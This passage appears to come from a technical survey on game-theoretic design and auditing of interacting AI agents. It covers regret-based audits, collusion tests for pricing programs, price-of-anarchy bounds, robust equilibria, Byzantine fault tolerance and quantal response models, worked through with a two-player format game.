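An outside auditor may have only a log, and estimating from it how often an agent chooses each action takes a lot of data. In the format game's mixed equilibrium, a change from 7/12 to 0.6 in the probability that player 1 chooses an action is enough to change player 2's best response. An auditor would need about 3,400 rounds to reduce the margin of error to the size of that change, and the agent would have to behave the same way throughout.

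Regret is often easier to check, because the auditor only has to compare what the agent earned with what other actions would have earned. But payoffs are often private. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos address this problem in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), which studies advertisers who bid for places beside search results. They look for every pair of a value $v$ and an error $\epsilon$ for which a bidder with value $v$ would have had regret of at most $\epsilon$. They call these pairs the rationalizable set and show that the set is convex.

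The same idea works in the format game. Suppose player 2 chose L in 60 rounds out of 100, player 1 always chose L, and the auditor doesn't know how much player 1 values agreement on S. Call that value $x$. Player 1 averaged 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 and would have averaged $0.4x - 1.2$ from always choosing S. Its regret is therefore at most $\epsilon$ if

$$\epsilon \ge 0.4x - 3.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon \ge 0.$$

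Any value of $x$ up to 8.5 fits the record with no regret, and any value up to 9 fits with a regret of 0.2.

This calculation assumes low regret to estimate the agent's payoffs, so the auditor can't use the same record to show that the assumption is true. If the auditor allows a large enough error, almost any behaviour fits some value. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) implements a version that picks the single value with the least regret. In the example, every value up to 8.5 would tie for least regret. To test whether an agent complies, the auditor needs to learn its payoffs from another source.

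*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test for sellers' pricing programs. A program passes if its records show low calibrated regret, which, like swap regret, measures how much more the program could have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one. The test doesn't depend on why prices are high. It can flag both sellers that punish undercutting and sellers that never tried undercutting, since both could have earned more against the prices their rivals actually charged.

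The auditor also needs to know what the seller would have earned at other prices. Sales records don't contain this, so pricing programs must collect extra data. For example, a seller that usually charges 10 could charge 8 in a random 1 per cent of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it would have about 100 observations at the lower price.

Suppose the seller sells an average of 10 units at a price of 10 and 14 units at a price of 8. If each unit costs 4 to make, the higher price earns 60 and the lower one 56, so the seller has no regret and the experiment costs it only 0.04 a round. If each unit costs 2, the higher price earns 80 and the lower one 84, so the seller should have charged 8. The lower price earns more whenever the unit cost is below 3. A seller with a unit cost of 2 could therefore pass the audit by persuading the regulator that its cost is 4.

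*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found in experiments that a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level. The paper also relaxes the requirement that programs give every possible price some chance of being chosen, so that the test can be applied to more efficient programs.

Agents can fail an audit and still be in equilibrium, because cooperation in a repeated game can be an equilibrium even when regret is high. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether to require low regret or an equilibrium of the repeated game.

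### Testing a list of strategies

When a game is too complicated to solve but the designer can run the agents, the designer can look for equilibria by simulation. In *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, researchers choose a few candidate strategies, simulate each combination many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table. They solve the table as an ordinary game, add strategies that might do better against the solution, and repeat. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) used this method to study whether network operators had an incentive to follow a proposed routing protocol. Madmon and Tennenholtz's table of 13 bargaining models is a similar analysis, but without the step of adding strategies and solving again.

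*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, stresses that the method's results are always relative to the strategies the researchers included. The plan in which player 2 adds structured summaries illustrates this. Suppose the researchers include only L and S for player 1, and only "L with summaries" and S for player 2. When player 1 chooses L, player 2 gets 2 from L with summaries and −2 from S, so the plan looks like an equilibrium. Once the researchers add plain L, which gives player 2 a payoff of 3, the plan is no longer an equilibrium.

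If each average may be off by 0.1, an agent that seems to have nothing to gain by deviating might really gain up to 0.2. More simulations reduce this error, but they can't show how a strategy would perform if nobody included it. The method is most convincing when the candidate strategies cover what companies would realistically deploy, and when researchers have also trained new agents specifically to beat the apparent equilibrium.

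### Changes after the test

KataGo's defended network was the same in the games the adversary never won and in those it won 92 per cent of the time; only the opponent had changed. An upper bound on exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game holds against any opponent, so Cepheus doesn't need a new test for each new player. Agents in the format game need a new test with each new partner, because whether L is a good choice depends on the partner.

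In either kind of game, a new version of the agent's own model requires a new test. The designer can record a fingerprint of the weights, prompt, tools and settings, and repeat the test whenever the fingerprint changes. If the vendor hosts the model and doesn't announce updates, the designer can instead run a small set of test games every day and look for shifts in the results.

Context is harder to fix in advance, since Claude Sonnet 5 stopped bidding truthfully when the same auction was described in different words. Tests should therefore use the wording, message history and tools the agent will have in deployment, and vary them as much as real users would.

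Suppose a designer runs 300 independent trials of two agents in the format game and sees no clashes. If the true clash rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the designer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That conclusion applies only to the versions, partners and prompts tested, so if player 2's company replaces its model, the 300 trials no longer support it.

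## What still holds when some agents do not comply

After player 2's company replaces its model, player 1's designer may know nothing about the new agent. If player 1 then plays its part of the mixed equilibrium, choosing L with probability 7/12, its expected payoff can be as low as 1/12. Choosing L with probability 5/12 instead guarantees an expected payoff of 11/12.

### Playing safe

"Security strategy" is another name for a maximin strategy, such as player 1 choosing L with probability 5/12. If player 1 chooses L with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $7p - 2$ when player 2 chooses L and $3 - 5p$ when player 2 chooses S. Raising $p$ increases the first payoff and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $p = 5/12$.

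*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) shows that the match with the equilibrium payoff extends beyond this example. In any game with two players and two actions each, where no action is dominated and no two actions tie, a mixed security strategy guarantees a player exactly its expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The security strategy also requires less information, because player 1's 5/12 depends only on its own payoffs, whereas the 7/12 depends on player 2's.

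An agent that plays safe in the format game gives up the chance to coordinate, which would earn even the less favoured player 3. If both agents play safe, they clash 37 times in 72, as often as in the mixed equilibrium. Either could then earn 25/12 by always choosing its preferred format while the other still plays safe. Even a rough forecast can therefore be worth acting on. If player 1's designer thinks that player 2 will choose L about 60 per cent of the time, always choosing L earns an expected 2.2, and it still earns more than the 11/12 from playing safe as long as player 2 chooses L more than 5/12 of the time.

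When the security strategy is a single action, it can guarantee less than the equilibrium payoff. In Tennenholtz's example, player 1 gets 100 or 40 from its first action and 60 or 50 from its second, depending on what player 2 does, so the second action guarantees 50. In the only equilibrium, player 1 mixes the two actions evenly and expects 52, which is 2 more than the guarantee, but the same mixture averages only 45 if player 2 always makes the choice that is worse for player 1.

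Tennenholtz calls a strategy $C$-competitive if it guarantees at least $1/C$ of the equilibrium payoff. In one of his cases, many users send messages over two lines. Suppose 900 users share a fast line worth 900 in total and a slow one worth 450, and the users on each line divide its value equally. In equilibrium, 600 take the fast line, 300 take the slow one, and each gets 1.5. A cautious user picks the fast line with probability 1/3 and the slow one with probability 2/3. The worst the others can do is split evenly, which makes the fast line worth 2 to each user and the slow one worth 1. The cautious user still expects about 1.33, or 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. A user that always took the fast line could end up with 1.

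### Small temptations and large losses

A security strategy protects the agent that plays it, but a designer responsible for the whole system also needs to know how much one agent's deviation harms the others. Approximate equilibrium doesn't limit that harm, because it limits only what the deviating agent can gain.

Halpern gives an example in which no agent gains by deviating. A group of agents is bargaining, and each gets a payoff of 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is a strict equilibrium because an agent who leaves alone gets 1 instead of 2, but that departure also reduces every other agent's payoff from 2 to 0.

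If each agent leaves by mistake 1 per cent of the time, an agent that stays in a group of 50 finds everybody else still there about 61 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.22. In a group of 70, its expected payoff is slightly less than the 1 it would get by leaving, so it would do better to leave. The same error rate therefore removes the reason to comply in the larger group, even for agents that never make mistakes themselves.

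### Bounds on total cost for agents that only learn

In some games a designer can bound the group's loss without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach a Nash equilibrium. The usual measure of this loss is the price of anarchy, the agents' total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Suppose three agents share six servers, A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, and each server's delay equals the number of agents using it. Each agent can use either the A and B servers with its own number, or the other two agents' A servers and the next agent's B server (agent 3 uses B1). If all three use their own servers, each has a delay of 2, for a total of 6. If all three use the alternative, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each agent has a delay of 5, for a total of 15. An agent that switched back alone would be the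 third user of its A server and the second user of its B server, so its delay would still be 5. The worse outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is at least 15/6, or 5/2.

It can't be worse than that in any affine congestion game, meaning one in which the cost of using a resource is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, presents the proof as a case of a general method. Let $C_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s cost in outcome $s$, $C(s)$ the total, and $s^*$ the cheapest outcome. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

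$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched to its part of $s^*$. In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so $C(s)$ is at most the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

$$C(s) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

For affine congestion games, suppose that $z$ agents use a resource in $s$ and $y$ agents use it in $s^*$. Each of those $y$ agents, switching alone, would share the resource with at most $z$ others. Whole numbers always satisfy

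$$y(z+1) \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2.$$

Applying this to every resource shows that the game is smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so $\lambda/(1-\mu) = 5/2$.

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to rule out gains from switching to one fixed action. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out the same gains, so Roughgarden's bound holds there too, and hence for the average play of agents whose regret vanishes. If some agents do have regret, the argument shows how much it matters. Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s average regret, or zero if that is negative. In an affine congestion game,

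$$\text{average total cost} \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{2}\, C(s^*) + \tfrac{3}{2}\sum_i R_i.$$

In the server example, one agent with an average regret of 2 raises the limit from 15 to 18. The designer needs some upper limit on that agent's regret, but doesn't need to know why it plays badly.

A bound this robust can be looser than necessary when the agents would reach a pure equilibrium. If each agent picks one of several parallel links with affine costs, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/3. Roughgarden points out that no smoothness argument can prove this, because its bound would also apply to mixed equilibria, which can be worse.

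Some games have no useful smoothness bound. In the format game, suppose both agents choose S. If either switched alone to L, their choices would clash, so the hypothetical payoffs from the two switches add up to −4, even though both choosing L would yield 8. Roughgarden describes the same problem in games where agents build a network together, because combining parts of two good networks can produce a disconnected one. The method works best for congestion, where an agent that makes the wrong choice adds a limited cost. According to *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019), it fails if the system's cost exceeds the sum of the agents' costs in even one outcome. This could easily happen on a platform that includes harm to outsiders in the system's cost.

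### Coalitions and faulty agents

Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one agent deviating alone. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define two stronger requirements. A set of strategies is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ agents can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. It is $t$-immune if no complying agent is worse off, whatever up to $t$ others do. Under a $(k,t)$-robust set of strategies, the coalition cannot gain even when $t$ other agents misbehave.

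In Halpern's bargaining game, everyone staying at the table is a $k$-resilient equilibrium for every $k$, since no coalition gains by leaving. It is not even 1-immune, because a single agent who leaves hurts those who stay. The two properties also differ in the format game, even when only one agent deviates.

| Strategies | Can an agent gain by deviating alone? | Can it hurt the other by deviating? |
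|---|---|---|
| Both choose L | No | Yes |
| The mixed equilibrium | No | Yes |
| Both play safe | Yes | No |

The outcome where both players choose L is also not 2-resilient. If they switch to S together, player 2 gains 2 and player 1 loses 2. Abraham and colleagues count this as a failure because only one member of the coalition has to gain. Someone who has hijacked several machines doesn't care whether each machine benefits, and a member that gains can pay the others to join.

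Abraham and colleagues' main example is secret sharing, in which any $m$ of $n$ agents can reconstruct a secret by pooling their shares. Each agent wants the secret and may prefer that others not get it, so it is tempted to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. In their protocol, a mediator deals new shares in every round. The shares encode the real secret with probability $\alpha$ and a dummy otherwise, and the agents can't tell which until they pool them. If anyone withholds a share, the agents stop for good.

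Suppose an agent gets 4 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and at most 10 if it withholds its share in a real round. Withholding then gives it at most $10\alpha$ on average, which is no better than 4 if $\alpha$ is 0.4 or less. At 0.4, the agents need two and a half rounds on average. The same calculation applies to every member of a coalition smaller than $m$, because such a coalition can't reconstruct the secret on its own.

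The agents can often replace the mediator by exchanging messages. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out how many agents this takes for the result to stay $(k,t)$-robust.

| Number of agents | What else they need | Smallest group for $k = t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3k+3t$ | Nothing | 7 |
| More than $2k+3t$ | Known payoffs, and a punishment that leaves everyone worse off | 6 |
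| More than $2k+2t$ | A way to broadcast to everyone | 5 |
| More than $k+3t$ | Cryptography | 5 |
| More than $k+t$ | Cryptography and a trusted registry of keys | 3 |

In the last three cases, a deviating agent may still gain a small amount. The paper also proves matching limits, showing that a group below a threshold can't replace some mediators under the conditions in that row. It acknowledges that the key registry moves trust elsewhere rather than removing it.

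These results assume that the game with a mediator has a robust equilibrium. Halpern notes that robust equilibria stronger than Nash don't always exist. *Rational Consensus* (2020) uses a weaker requirement called $f$-Nash equilibrium, under which no agent gains by deviating, whichever agents fail, if at most $f$ do. This preserves each agent's reason to comply but doesn't protect its payoff.

### Systems with broken and selfish machines

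Engineers of distributed systems have long designed for Byzantine faults, in which a machine may do anything, including send false messages. Their guarantees hold only if the number of faulty machines stays within a limit. If the machines belong to different owners, every one of them might deviate to save its owner money, so no limit below the total would be safe. A purely game-theoretic design instead assumes that every machine acts in its owner's interests, so one broken machine can disrupt it.

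*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) combines the two approaches. Its model includes Byzantine machines, which may be broken or malicious; altruistic machines, which follow the protocol even against their own interest; and rational machines, which deviate only when they benefit. The protocols tolerate up to $(n-2)/3$ Byzantine machines out of $n$, even if all the rest are rational. One intended use was a backup service in which 30 co-workers store each other's files. Up to 9 of their machines could be Byzantine, and the other 21 could all be rational.

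The protocol has to give machines a reason to comply. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, the two signed messages prove that it misbehaved, and the others can punish it. Silence is harder to punish because outsiders can't tell whether a machine failed to answer or its accuser is lying. Each machine therefore stops serving any machine that owes it a message. Where the protocol allows a choice of messages, it makes them all take the same effort, so that a machine has no reason to choose the less helpful one. It also makes late machines do extra work.

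Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational machines follow the protocol whenever it is a Nash equilibrium and that they don't collude. Machines that do collude count towards the limit on Byzantine machines. A trusted authority also controls membership, since otherwise one person could register enough machines to exceed that limit.

The limit applies to the total number of faulty machines, whatever causes the faults. If 12 of the 30 co-workers ran agents built on the same language model, one flaw in that model could make all 12 machines Byzantine at once. A designer should count how many agents share each model, prompt or vendor before deciding that nine failures are unlikely.

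### Designing for a model of error

A designer who expects frequent small mistakes, and not a few complete failures, can build them into the forecast. In quantal response equilibrium, every agent makes mistakes, costlier mistakes are rarer, and each agent takes the others' mistakes into account. In the most common version, an agent that would gain $\Delta$ by choosing L over S chooses L with probability

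$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose L. In the format game $\Delta$ is $12q - 5$ for player 1 and $12p - 7$ for player 2. Solving the two equations together gives the following results near the equilibrium in which both choose L.

| | Player 1 chooses S | Player 2 chooses S | Clashes | Total payoff |
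|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 5% | 10% | 14% | 6.3 |

Halving $\beta$ makes clashes about eighteen times as common, because each agent's mistakes weaken the other's reason to choose L. Error handling that prevented every clash and reduced payoffs by 0.5 a round would be worthwhile at $\beta = 0.5$ but not at $\beta = 1$. A designer who assumed the exact equilibrium would never include it. But the model doesn't solve the selection problem, since both values of $\beta$ also allow a solution near S.

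M equilibrium, proposed by Goeree and Louis, assumes less about the size of mistakes. It requires only that each agent choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that its beliefs, even if inaccurate, rank its actions correctly. These conditions allow a set of possible behaviours. In the format game, the set around L contains every case in which player 1 chooses L at least 7/12 of the time and player 2 chooses it at least half the time. The clash rate can be anything from zero to one half, and a designer who does not assume a particular error rate has to plan for that whole range.

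A flexible error model can fit almost any data. If player 1 chooses S nine times in ten even though L pays more, an analyst can suppose that an unobserved influence favours S nine times in ten. An analyst who can choose a separate pattern of errors for each action can reproduce any frequencies in a single game, so the model predicts nothing.

Designers can answer this objection by limiting the flexibility before they look at the data. With a single $\beta$ for both agents, the formula above implies that player 1 chooses L more often than player 2 for every positive $\beta$. A log that clearly showed the reverse would refute the single-$\beta$ model. M equilibrium has no parameters to adjust, and its three sets in the format game cover about 42 per cent of the possible pairs of probabilities, so it rules out the rest. A designer can also estimate $\beta$ in some games and test the forecast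 in others.

That last test matters most for language models, because rewording the rules or rescaling the payoffs can change how they play. So a value of $\beta$ estimated under one wording may be useless under another.

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023) look for the policy that does best against the worst approximate coarse correlated equilibrium among the other agents. This avoids choosing an error model. The approximate equilibria include the behaviour of agents whose payoffs differ slightly from the designer's estimates and of agents that fall slightly short of maximising.

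In the earlier game in which Down is dominant, suppose the row player plays Up 34 per cent of the time, just enough to make Right the column player's better reply. The row player then earns 3.66 from a perfectly rational opponent. But the column player gains only 0.02 by choosing Right, and if it overlooks that gain and chooses Left, the row player gets 1.66. If the designer wants protection against an opponent that may lose up to 0.2 a round through its mistakes, the best policy is to play Up about 70 per cent of the time. This policy earns 3.3 from a rational opponent and at least 2.94 from any opponent whose mistakes stay within that limit.

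Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient method can come within a known factor of it in smooth games, and that in linear congestion games the factor is 2/5, the inverse of Roughgarden's 5/2. They also used the same approach to train a tax policy for a simulated economy. The policy raised welfare by up to 15 per cent, even with imperfectly rational taxpayers absent from its training, although those taxpayers were learning programs.
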